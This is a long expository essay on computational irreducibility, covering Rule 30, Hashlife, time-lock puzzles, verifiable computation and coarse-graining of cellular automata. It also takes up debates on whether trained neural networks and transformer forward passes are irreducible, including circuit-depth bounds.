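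A string is deep if a short program can produce it, but only by running for a long time. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses have no description much shorter than themselves, but they are also shallow because printing a stored list is quick. Rule 30's row after a million steps has a short description, and it is deep if no comparably short program produces it much faster, but nobody knows whether such a program exists.

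Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by logical depth but decided against it. The state of a single cell can't be deep, because either "print 1" or "print 0" produces it immediately, even though finding out which is correct may take a very long computation. Irreducibility therefore has to be defined in terms of one program that gives the right answer for every n.

### Shortcuts that are easy to miss

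Failure to find a shortcut by studying a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, shows why. It relies on a limit in the Game of Life: influences travel at most one cell per step. An 8 × 8 block therefore determines its central 4 × 4 block two steps later, whatever lies outside. A 16 × 16 block determines its central 8 × 8 block four steps later, and each further doubling of the side doubles the number of steps.

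Hashlife stores the result for each block and reuses it whenever the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time. It builds the results for large blocks from the stored results for smaller ones. A glider gun keeps producing the same blocks, so Hashlife can soon jump ahead by billions of steps. Nobody has to recognise the gun or work out a formula for it. In a disordered pattern most blocks are new, and the extra bookkeeping may even make the program slower than ordinary simulation. These patterns all follow the same universal rule, so how much one can skip depends on the pattern as well as the rule.

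In other cases a shortcut exists but only one person can use it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed such a process in 1996, which they called a time-lock puzzle. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N, and repeats this many times. Starting from 2 with N = 33, ten squarings give

4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16

so the answer is 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 33 = 3 × 11. It follows that powers of 2 have the same remainder whenever their exponents differ by a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20. The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16, with no need for the ten squarings.

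With a number as small as 33, anyone can also see that the remainders repeat every four squarings. Real puzzles use an N hundreds of digits long. Only the puzzle's setter knows how to factor it, and the cycle is far too long to find. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle that needed almost 80 trillion squarings and expected it to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He still had to do all the squarings, but his processor was faster than Rivest had planned for.

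For all practical purposes, the repeated squaring was irreducible to Fabrot, but it was not irreducible by Bedau's criterion, because the factors that allow a shortcut follow from N whether or not anyone has found them. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that someone who can't factor N has to do the squarings one after another.

### Checking a run without repeating it

Once someone has run an irreducible process, others can check the outcome with much less work. Krzysztof Pietrzak described a simple way to do this for repeated squaring in 2018. The common claim that one has to run such a process to know its outcome therefore applies at most to the first person to find out.

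Suppose Alice claims that ten squarings turn 2 into 16, again with N = 33. Bob asks for the number after five squarings, and Alice says it is 4. She has made two claims, that five squarings turn 2 into 4 and that five squarings turn 4 into 16. Bob picks a random number, say 3, and uses it to combine the claims. He multiplies 2³ by 4 to get 32, and 4³ by 16 to get 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. If both claims are true, five squarings must turn 32 into 1, and they do.

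Bob has replaced a claim about ten squarings with a claim about five. He can keep halving the number in the same way, so a million squarings take about 20 rounds. If Alice lies, she can't get through a round unless Bob picks an unlucky number, which is extremely unlikely when N is large and suitably chosen.

Other methods work for computations in general. The person who ran the computation, called the prover, encodes the record of the run as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so even one false entry in the record changes the values at almost every point. The checker can therefore catch an error by asking about a few random points.

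In an interactive proof, the checker sends random questions and the prover answers them. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 that the checker's work can grow roughly with the sequential depth of a computation instead of its total size. A million steps of Rule 30 have a depth of a million and a total size of a trillion updates. Succinct proofs, which Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed in the 1990s, reduce the checker's work further, to roughly a power of the logarithm of the running time. These proofs rely on unproved assumptions in cryptography, since a prover with enough computing power could fake a proof.

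So even if a process is irreducible, somebody who never ran it can be almost certain of its outcome. This supports Durán and Formanek's view that opaque simulations can produce knowledge. Checking a proof doesn't help with prediction, because the prover has to finish the run first. It also doesn't explain the result, so Bob learns that ten squarings give 16 but not why.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered a total of $30,000 for answers to three questions about the middle column of cells that Rule 30 produces from a single black cell.

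| Question | Evidence in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Does the column stay non-periodic for ever? | It doesn't become periodic in the first billion steps |
| Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? | 500,025,038 of the first billion cells are black |
| Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps? | Direct simulation takes about n² |

Only the last question is directly about shortcuts. If the column became periodic, there would be an excellent shortcut, but a column could be non-periodic and perfectly balanced and still be easy to predict. Wolfram mentions Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, whose digits never settle into a repeating pattern and are all equally frequent in the long run. Finding its nth digit takes only a little arithmetic. Even a yes to the last question wouldn't show that Rule 30 is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, because a method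 that took n√n steps would be consistent with a yes and still be much faster than simulation.

The counts of black and white cells look like those from fair coin tosses. The first billion cells include 50,076 more black cells than white, and the standard deviation of that difference for a fair coin is about 32,000. But such evidence can mislead. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps the same colour for at least a million.

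The most progress has been on the first question. Under Rule 30, a cell's state, its right neighbour's state and the cell's next state together determine the left neighbour's state. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both were periodic, the whole pattern to their left would be periodic too, which is impossible when the pattern starts from a single black cell. This argument, which Jen gave in 1986, doesn't work for one column alone.

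Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, excludes the simplest kind of periodic column, one that stays the same colour for ever. The paper proves that if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many, no column can become permanently white or permanently black. For a column to stay white for ever when the row isn't all white, the starting cells far enough to its left would have to alternate between black and white without end, which requires infinitely many black cells. A short further argument excludes permanently black columns, which, as Condrey notes, a theorem of Jen's had already excluded. If all the black cells start within w places of a column, that column can begin with at most w + 2 cells of the same colour.

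Condrey's paper is a preprint from September 2026. Condrey discloses using Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, for help with the drafting, the scripts and the reference search, and takes responsibility for the proofs. The paper doesn't rule out a column that eventually alternates between black and white, or one with any longer period, so the first prize problem remains open.

Another preprint from the same month, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), tests for shortcuts like Rule 90's, which work from the binary digits of the step number. The simplest device of this kind reads the digits one at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and outputs a colour at the end. Any such device that reads from the last digit to the first would need at least 8,191 states to reproduce the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's middle column. This excludes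 devices with fewer states but not larger ones, and the paper states that its results don't answer the prize questions.

On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if the starting row is random, every cell is black with a probability of exactly one half. This is because a random left neighbour is equally likely to flip the result or leave it unchanged, whatever the other two cells are. The proof doesn't apply to the prize problems, which start from a single black cell and involve no randomness.

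*Rule 30 Resolved*, posted in March 2026 on Zenodo, a repository where researchers post their own work, also claims a full solution of Rule 30, using a "structural resolution" based on an "energetic framework". Its central result holds only under stability conditions that the abstract assumes. Condrey's preprint, six months later, still treats the first problem as unsolved, and nobody has published a proof that settles the third.

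## 2004 to 2026: predicting irreducible systems approximately

The prizes for Rule 30 and the proofs about Rule 110 concern the exact colours of particular cells. Predictions rarely need that much detail. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a boiler without knowing where any of the molecules are. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* whether automata that seem irreducible also become predictable if we don't try to predict every cell.

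### Coarse-graining an automaton

Coarse-graining means describing a system by blocks or averages and discarding the finer detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a map P that turns each block into one coarse cell. P has to lose information, so at least two different blocks must become the same coarse cell.
3. Take every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule F for N steps, and record what the middle block becomes.
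4. Check whether the coarse state of the middle block depends only on the coarse states of the three blocks at the start. If it does, the results define a coarse rule G. If it doesn't, try another P or another N.

A successful choice satisfies

P(Fᴺ(a)) = G(P(a)) for every row a

Running the original rule for N steps and then mapping gives the same coarse row as mapping first and then running the coarse rule for one step. The prediction is approximate only because it leaves out detail, and everything it does predict is exactly right.

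One of their examples is Rule 146, a class 3 rule that produces a random-looking pattern. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. Each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black. The general method would require checking all 512 arrangements of nine cells, but a short argument is enough here.

Three adjacent black cells need three overlapping triples above them, each of which is 111, 100 or 001. The first triple can't be 001, because the next would have to start with 01 and none of the three does. It can't be 100 either, because only 001 can follow 100, which leaves no possible third triple. So the first is 111, and since only 111 can follow 111, all three are. Three black cells in a row therefore come only from five black cells in a row, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. After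 three steps, a block of three cells is entirely black exactly when it and both its neighbouring blocks were entirely black at the start.

That is Rule 128, for which Fukś gives a formula. After 3t steps of Rule 146, a three-cell block is entirely black exactly when all 6t + 3 cells that could affect it started black. This is a shortcut for answering one question about a rule that otherwise looks hard to predict.

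But the question isn't very interesting. If the starting row is random, the chance that a given block is entirely black after 30 steps is 1 in 2⁶³, or about one in nine quintillion, so anyone could answer "not all black" every time and practically never be wrong. The coarse rule correctly describes the shrinking of long black stretches but leaves out the rest of the pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a map can discard. Irrelevant detail soon stops making any difference. With blocks of six cells, for example, they could merge two pairs of the 64 possible blocks under Rule 146 without losing anything that affected its long-term behaviour. Other detail is relevant. Replacing one block that isn't entirely black with another can change the fine pattern over an ever wider area, even though the coarse row stays the same. A complicated rule can become a simple one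 only if the map discards relevant detail.

### Which rules they could coarse-grain

They tried all 256 elementary rules and succeeded with 240, including members of all four classes. They never found a simple rule that became complicated after coarse-graining. These four examples show how much the results differ in value:

| Original rule | Cells per block | Coarse rule | What the coarse rule predicts |
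|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | Which blocks are entirely black |
| Rule 105 | 2 | Rule 150 | Which pairs of cells match |
| Rule 184 | 2 | A rule with three states | Whether each stretch of road holds no cars, one or two |
| Rule 110 | 5 | Rule 0 | That the block 01010 never appears after the start |

The coarse version of Rule 184, the traffic model, is useful because it shows what a driver would want to know: where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where it jams. But Rule 184 was never hard to predict, and mathematicians have exact formulas for it. Rule 105 is additive apart from a swap of colours, so it already had a shortcut as good as Rule 90's.

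Rule 110 is the important case because it is universal. No row can produce the block 01010, as a check of the 128 possible rows of seven cells above it confirms. If P makes this block black and every other block white, the coarse row is entirely white after the first step and stays white. Rule 0 gives the same result because it turns every cell white in one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld concede in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that this predictable aspect of Rule 110 is trivial.

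The later paper also describes a lossless way to speed up Rule 110. After the first N steps, many blocks of N cells can no longer occur, so one can delete their entries from the lookup table. With blocks of 21 cells, the remaining table is about 3% of its full size. However, the speedup at any given block size is still a constant factor, as it is with the ordinary lookup table.

They found a somewhat better example in a universal automaton with 14 states that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed. The design leaves some entries of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its state. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gives a coarse version with four states, in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly represents three kinds of stationary structure but leaves out everything that moves between them.

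The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. In 2006 they suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. A table for blocks of ten cells has about a billion entries, but the eight digits of the elementary rule generate all of them, so the table is very regular. In their experiments, regular tables were easier to coarse-grain. They also tested thousands of randomly chosen automata and found that, with large enough blocks, nearly every one had some block it could never produce. Any such automaton can be reduced to Rule 0 in the same way as Rule 110.

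This last finding doesn't help with Rule 30. Under all 16 of these rules, changing one particular outer neighbour always changes the result, so one can work backwards from any block to a row that produces it. Because no block is impossible, the trivial method of reducing a rule to Rule 0 doesn't work here. Whether Rule 30 has some other coarse version remains unknown.

Goldenfeld concluded that "computational irreducibility is not the right way to measure complexity". *Complexity is Elusive*, in Physical Review Focus, reports that Wolfram called the 2004 article a "nice, small paper" that was useful but not very surprising, and said that the interesting issue is when large-scale rules emerge. The results support his reply, because nobody had claimed that every question about an irreducible system is hard, and finding an easy question doesn't show that the questions people care about are easy.

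A coarse rule can be more informative if it doesn't have to be exact. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, point out that many exact coarse-grainings end in a rule that turns everything white or everything black, which gives no information about the original. When they allowed errors, they found 322 coarse-grainings with blocks of two in one experiment, compared with 182 exact ones. Rule 186, for example, reduces exactly to Rule 128, which captures only some triangles that soon disappear. It reduces inexactly to Rule 170, which shifts the whole row one place to the left at each step and captures the diagonal stripes that persist. To predict a cell under Rule 170 t steps ahead, one only has to look t places to its right.

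### Prediction as a matter of degree

Tabatabaei Ghomi used Israeli and Goldenfeld's results in a more general argument against Bedau and Huneman. He considered several precise definitions of irreducibility and argued that each rules out prediction only if prediction is held to an extreme standard. The halting problem rules out only a single method that works in all cases, and definitions based on running time apply only in the very long run.

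A third reading relies on NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. His example is finding the shortest route that visits each of 100 towns once and returns to the start. He cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries. But this hardness applies to exact solutions, and computer scientists have fast methods that find good routes. He adds that even an amoeba can find approximate solutions to such problems. (The estimate is for trying routes one by one. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of towns, which makes his point stronger.)

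Scientific predictions never meet these extreme standards. Measurements contain noise, many laws give only probabilities, computers store numbers with only seven to sixteen digits, and small errors grow. Every model works only under certain assumptions. We still call eclipses and chemical reactions predictable, so Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that an irreducible process can be predictable in every sense that matters to science.

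He illustrates degrees of prediction with four imaginary weather forecasters and the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. In his example, it rains on all ten days. For each day, one adds up the squared differences between the stated probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not). The score is the average of these daily sums.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
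|---|---|---|
| Archangel | Rain every day, with 100% confidence | 0 |
| Cautious | Rain on six days and sun on four, with 60% confidence | 0.48 |
| Bold | The same as Cautious, but with 90% confidence | 0.66 |
| Demon | Sun every day, with 100% confidence | 2 |

Cautious scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 on a day when she gives a 60% chance to the weather that occurs, and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 on a day when she gives 60% to the weather that doesn't. Over six days of the first kind and four of the second, she averages 0.48. Bold is right just as often but scores worse because she is overconfident.

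Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this leaves defenders of weak emergence with two bad options. They can insist on perfect prediction, as Bedau did in 2008 when he wrote of accurate and complete derivations. But no natural phenomenon is perfectly predictable, so everything in nature would be emergent. If they accept a lower standard instead, irreducibility no longer guarantees that emergent phenomena are unpredictable. The required precision would also depend on people's purposes, so weak emergence would lose the objective basis that made it attractive.

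### How defenders can reply

The first option is better than he suggests. Most of the reasons he gives for why scientific prediction is imperfect, such as noise and chance, are reasons why people lack facts, but Bedau's definition takes all the micro facts as given. With those facts, one can predict an ideal pendulum or Rule 90 perfectly without simulation, but nobody knows how to do this for Rule 30. So a standard of perfect prediction doesn't make every system emergent, at least among mathematical models.

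Tabatabaei Ghomi would probably reply, as he does to a version of Huneman's view, that a purely theoretical difference can't explain why a traffic jam strikes people as emergent and a swinging pendulum doesn't, because neither is perfectly predictable in practice. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants weak emergence to explain such impressions. It matters less for the question of opacity in principle, which already excludes noise and missing facts.

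Another reply is that some questions don't have approximate answers. A Game of Life pattern either dies out eventually or it doesn't, and a cell is either black or white. If the result of a long computation is the key to an encrypted message, one wrong digit makes the key useless.

But forecasts of a yes-or-no question can still be partly right, by being right more often than chance. The Brier score grades such forecasts. A forecaster who gives every outcome a 50% chance scores 0.5, so Cautious does only slightly better than someone who knows nothing, and Bold does worse. For an irreducible process, the important question is whether any fast method can do noticeably better than always giving a 50% chance.

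Irreducible systems can't always be predicted faster, even approximately. Computer scientists have constructed problems on which every much faster method is right for only about half of the inputs. These problems are contrived, but the middle column of Rule 30 may be a natural example, since nobody has published a fast method that predicts its distant cells noticeably better than a coin toss. Other features of the same column are easy to predict. For example, a guess that half of its first billion cells are black is wrong by only one part in 20,000. How predictable an irreducible process is therefore depends on which of its features we want to predict.

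For the same reason, Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far when he says that coarse-graining always removes irreducibility. His example is the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, which shows only that one block never returns. A coarse description can be as hard to predict as the original. If a map merges only blocks whose differences soon disappear, the coarse rule still has to reproduce all of the original's long-term behaviour. Similarly, approximation doesn't always make an NP-hard problem easier. In the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP.

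Huneman has a different reply, because on his account a predictable higher level is part of what makes a process emergent. Tabatabaei Ghomi considers three versions of this:

- **The parts are unpredictable and the whole is predictable.** He answers that irreducibility doesn't make the parts unpredictable by ordinary standards either.
- **Perfect prediction is impossible and rougher prediction is possible.** He accepts that irreducibility can guarantee the first half, but says that in practice this is true of everything in nature.
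- **Coarse-graining makes the phenomenon predictable.** He likes this version best, but it needs a rule for how much coarse-graining is allowed, or else emergence has to come in degrees.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's own results also raise a problem for the last version. Nearly every automaton has some trivial coarse version, so the existence of a predictable higher level distinguishes very little. Huneman would have to require that the higher level be informative. Weeks and colleagues suggest measuring this by mutual information, which is how much knowing the coarse row reduces uncertainty about the fine one. It would be zero for a coarse row that is always white.

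Tabatabaei Ghomi doubts that anyone can measure degrees of emergence objectively, because a measure like Hovda's depends on the chosen system of derivation. But a measure can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but two people who use the same ruler in the same way will agree. Similarly, one could fix a question and a permitted error, then measure how fast the necessary computation grows. Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote in 2006 that the choice of a coarse description is both subjective and dictated by the system, since people choose among the descriptions it allows.

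In 2023, Zwirn still defended irreducibility as an objective basis for emergence, one that can be stated without mentioning an observer. To answer Tabatabaei Ghomi fully, a defender of this view would need to prove that some natural phenomenon is hard to predict even approximately.

### Is there a method for finding coarse descriptions?

Israeli and Goldenfeld found their coarse rules by searching. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint from July 2026 without peer review, argues that no general method could replace such searches. Its title refers to a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that people might reduce everything to simple laws and still be unable to reconstruct the world from them. The preprint describes four barriers between knowing a system's rule and having a short description of its large-scale behaviour:

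| Barrier | The difficulty | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Simulation is possible but too expensive | Large systems |
| Weak | Simulation works, but there is no general shortcut | Finite and infinite systems |
| Strong | No algorithm answers the question in every case | Only systems of unlimited size |
| Algorithmic | A short description may not exist, and no algorithm can always find the best one | Finite systems too, according to the preprint |

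The preprint uses "strong" in a different sense from Bedau's, and it acknowledges that the answer to an undecidable question still follows from the rule and the starting state.

The preprint shows that a short description may not exist by using an automaton that imitates a Turing machine, and a coarse description that records only the symbol the machine is reading. If the machine reads along its tape, the coarse history is just the tape's contents. Most long strings of symbols have no description much shorter than themselves, so most of these histories don't either. The proof is correct, but it has little to do with irreducibility, because all the complexity comes from the starting state. Someone who can't predict the history only lacks facts about the tape, and could derive the history immediately if given them.

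The other half of the algorithmic barrier relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. No algorithm can calculate this for every string, because some shorter candidate programs might run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones. The preprint infers that no algorithm can always find the best coarse description.

A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by setting a time limit and discarding every program that exceeds it, since a program that runs longer than the simulation is no use as a shortcut. The search is then finite, so the remaining obstacle is the time it takes, which may be impossibly long, rather than uncomputability. The preprint's claim about single finite systems is also doubtful, because for any finite collection of strings, some program can list the right answers.

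Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument applies here too, since scientists want good descriptions and don't need a guarantee of the best one in every case. The preprint describes successes such as Israeli and Goldenfeld's as exceptions that depend on special structure in the rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, so "exceptions" is an odd word, but it is reasonable if trivial coarse-grainings don't count.

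The preprint is more helpful on why physics has so many successful large-scale laws. One reason is that the random variation in an average of many weakly related quantities shrinks with the square root of their number. An average over a trillion of them varies about a million times less than a single quantity, which is why a gas has a steady pressure. Another reason is that in many materials, most small-scale details matter less as we describe the material in larger blocks, so a few quantities are enough to describe the whole. Neither reason requires a shortcut for predicting the motion of individual molecules.

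### Neural networks trained on automata

Researchers have also trained neural networks on automata, which is another way to search for regularities without knowing in advance what to look for. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon trained networks to predict several steps of the game at once. A network with 2n + 1 layers can compute n steps exactly, but networks of this minimal size rarely learned to do so, and only much larger ones succeeded reliably. Even the minimal network isn't a shortcut, because each additional step requires two more layers.

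Mikhail Burtsev's *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) tested transformers, the type of network used in language models. They learned to predict the next row accurately, even for rules that were not in the training data. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead without producing the rows in between, though adding layers helped. This is what one would expect if the networks were learning to apply the rule repeatedly rather than finding a shortcut.

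A network can also learn to recognise an automaton without being able to predict it. *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations* (Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) tested image-recognition networks on pictures in which each row was the next step of an automaton. Half of the pictures had their pixels shuffled, and the networks had to distinguish these from the rest. In the main experiment, each rule had 8,000 training pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and 2,000 test pictures. The rules had two to six states per cell and took two to twenty neighbours into account.

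As the number of states and neighbours grew, performance dropped abruptly from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. But in a separate test of all 256 elementary rules, a fully retrained network classified every picture correctly, including those from Rule 30. Recognising a picture of Rule 30 only requires noticing that small groups of cells fit together in the right way. This takes no more work at step one million than at step one, and it doesn't help determine what step one million looks like.

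Lei and colleagues also joined pictures from two different rules side by side. The networks' performance mostly followed their performance on the easier rule, even when that rule covered only a small part of the picture. They had learned whichever regularity was easiest to pick up, which in these experiments was a local statistical pattern rather than a faster way to compute later rows.

A network that predicted thousands of steps from new starting rows, with far fewer layers than steps, would be evidence of a real shortcut. Better results over a few steps would not be enough, because a large network could simply store a lookup table. Failure would not rule out a shortcut either. Rule 90 has one, but it requires checking whether an odd number of certain cells are black, and standard training methods are notoriously bad at discovering this kind of rule when many cells are involved.

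## 2022 to 2026: the claim that trained networks are irreducible

The networks trained on automata mostly learned to apply the rule repeatedly. Several writers have claimed that a trained network is also irreducible, and that nobody can therefore find out what it will do except by running it.

In a 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Wolfram pointed out that its network computes each word in a single pass without loops, which makes it poorly suited to irreducible computation. He also saw a tension between irreducibility and learning, because learning depends on regularities. He concluded that writing an essay is a computationally shallower task than people had thought.

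In a 2024 essay, Stephen Wolfram trained systems much simpler than neural networks, similar to cellular automata, by randomly changing their rules and keeping the changes that didn't worsen the results. The trained systems worked, but he could see no plan in how they did so. He argued that machine learning uses whatever irreducible processes happen to produce the desired results. On this view, people can trace every step of a network but can't expect an overall explanation in human terms, and forcing networks to be understandable would keep them from using the processes that make them powerful. Writers on AI policy have since used the argument to warn against laws that demand complete explanations.

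The two essays are compatible if each sweep contains only small pieces of irreducible computation. But the later essay's evidence is mostly that the solutions look complicated, and Rule 90 also looks complicated even though it is reducible.

The 2022 forum post *The limited upside of interpretability* attributes irreducibility to the interactions between an AI agent and its environment. Ecologists often can't predict what an invasive species will do, and the post argues that advanced AI systems will probably resemble ecosystems more than planets. If so, the most efficient way to predict an agent's behavior would be to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, and studying its internal workings in detail would provide no shortcut.

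### A matter of degree

Several readers objected in the comments. One wrote that irreducibility treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree, and that this "obscures more than it clarifies". Chemists and ecologists both use simplified models, but the chemists' models hold up much better in new conditions. The commenter thought nobody could say in advance which of the two sciences the study of networks would resemble.

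Another reader gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. A third said the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to people, whom we predict quite well from their goals and habits. The post's author agreed completely and explained that the main point had been how hard it is to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. That claim is much weaker and doesn't depend on irreducibility.

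The post also attributes the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, to irreducibility. But neuroscientists didn't have a complete map of the connections they were trying to simulate. With a trained network, by contrast, researchers can read every number inside it at any moment, change any of them, and run it again, as one reader pointed out. The post acknowledges this easier access but says it doesn't seem to remove irreducibility. That may be true, but the failure of a project that lacked such access isn't evidence of irreducibility.

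### An argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a conclusion like Wolfram's in a different way. Large language models (LLMs) are networks trained to predict text. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, were programs in which people had written down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

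1. Suppose that some set of human-readable rules completely described what a language model does.
2. That set of rules would be an expert system.
3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists.

The third step relies on history, which covers only the rules that people managed to write down after interviewing experts. It doesn't show that every possible set of rules is weaker. A network's own program is a set of billions of rules, each of which anyone can read, such as "multiply this number by that one, then add the result to a third." If Cheng's point is that nobody can read so many, the obstacle is their number.

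Even if the proof worked, it would show only that the rules don't cover some of a model's abilities, not that those abilities are the valuable ones. Language models can add numbers, for example, which is useful and follows rules taught in school.

Cheng also argues that rules are discrete, whereas the quantities in a network vary continuously and all depend on one another. But the formula for a pendulum describes continuous motion in one line. The quantities in a network are also not strictly continuous, because a digital computer stores each one with a fixed number of digits.

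### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Cheng cites a theorem by Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, as a related but weaker result. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. K is Kolmogorov complexity again, here the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The Complexity Gap Theorem states that, for some constant c,

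if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

The proof is that if g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) couldn't be larger than K(g).

This is correct, but an error on one input may matter very little. Suppose a model follows a simple rule on every input except one particular string of a thousand random letters. The rule is a much shorter description than the model itself, and people who use it will almost certainly never notice the error.

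Rao also has a theorem about random functions, which have no regularities. According to the theorem, any description even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That can't be right, because a function of 20 yes-or-no variables has a table of 1,048,576 entries. Replacing 1,000 of them with a rule for guessing would give wrong outputs for less than 0.1% of the inputs. The inequality in Rao's proof holds only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length.

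Neither theorem concerns irreducibility, because K measures a program's length, not its running time. By this measure, even Rule 30 has a short and perfect explanation.

This measure can differ greatly from what people mean by an explanation. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. If its developers fix the random choices in advance, the training program determines every number in the finished network. That program is much shorter than the network, so "run this training program" counts as a short explanation without any errors, even though a chess player would learn nothing from it about why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop.

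To judge whether a network is irreducible, we need to know how long its computations are and whether anyone could shorten them. The answer depends on whether we mean one output, a long generated text, the training run or the network's behaviour on all possible inputs.

### A single forward pass

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, it takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines a token's numbers with a weighted average of other tokens' numbers, a step called attention, and then transforms the result.

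A longer text makes this computation wider, but the number of layers stays the same. Theorists have used this fact to place transformers in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and it can have any number of inputs. These gates let a circuit add up a list of numbers of any length in a fixed number of stages, and attention consists mainly of such sums.

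William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the best-known version of the theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They assumed that a transformer reading n tokens stores its numbers with at most c log n bits, for some constant c. If it has d layers, a threshold circuit (one built from gates like these) can then do the same computation with a depth of

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

where d⊕ is the fixed depth needed to add up a list. The length of the text, n, doesn't appear.

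Other versions make different assumptions. Strobl (2023) explains in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* that a 2022 proof covered transformers whose attention averages equally over the highest-scoring tokens, but didn't show that one simple procedure can build the circuits for every input length. Strobl proves that one can. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers with far more digits than any practical computer would use.

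*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that the limit is also tight in one sense, since transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ if they receive enough extra tokens that carry no information. The extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel but add no sequential steps.

Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so if P and NC are different, no transformer can predict it in one pass for every number of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls transformers "provably incapable" of solving general problems of this kind, which is too strong because it assumes that some polynomial-time problems can't be solved by shallow circuits, and nobody has proved this. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) makes the more careful claim that if anyone proves a problem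 lies outside TC⁰, log-precision transformers can't solve it in one pass.

These theorems describe what happens as texts get longer without limit, but real models have a maximum length. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore calculated numbers for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They allowed each operation to take at most two numbers as input, so adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. For the largest model, which has 27 billion weights (the numbers that training sets), the sequential depth of a pass over T tokens is at most

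11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this is 11,662. Going from 1,024 tokens to the maximum adds only 140 steps.

The total work is much larger, because the model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 54 billion. A person doing one per second, eight hours a day, would need more than 5,000 years for one token. But enough people sharing the work at the same speed could finish the whole pass in a little over three hours.

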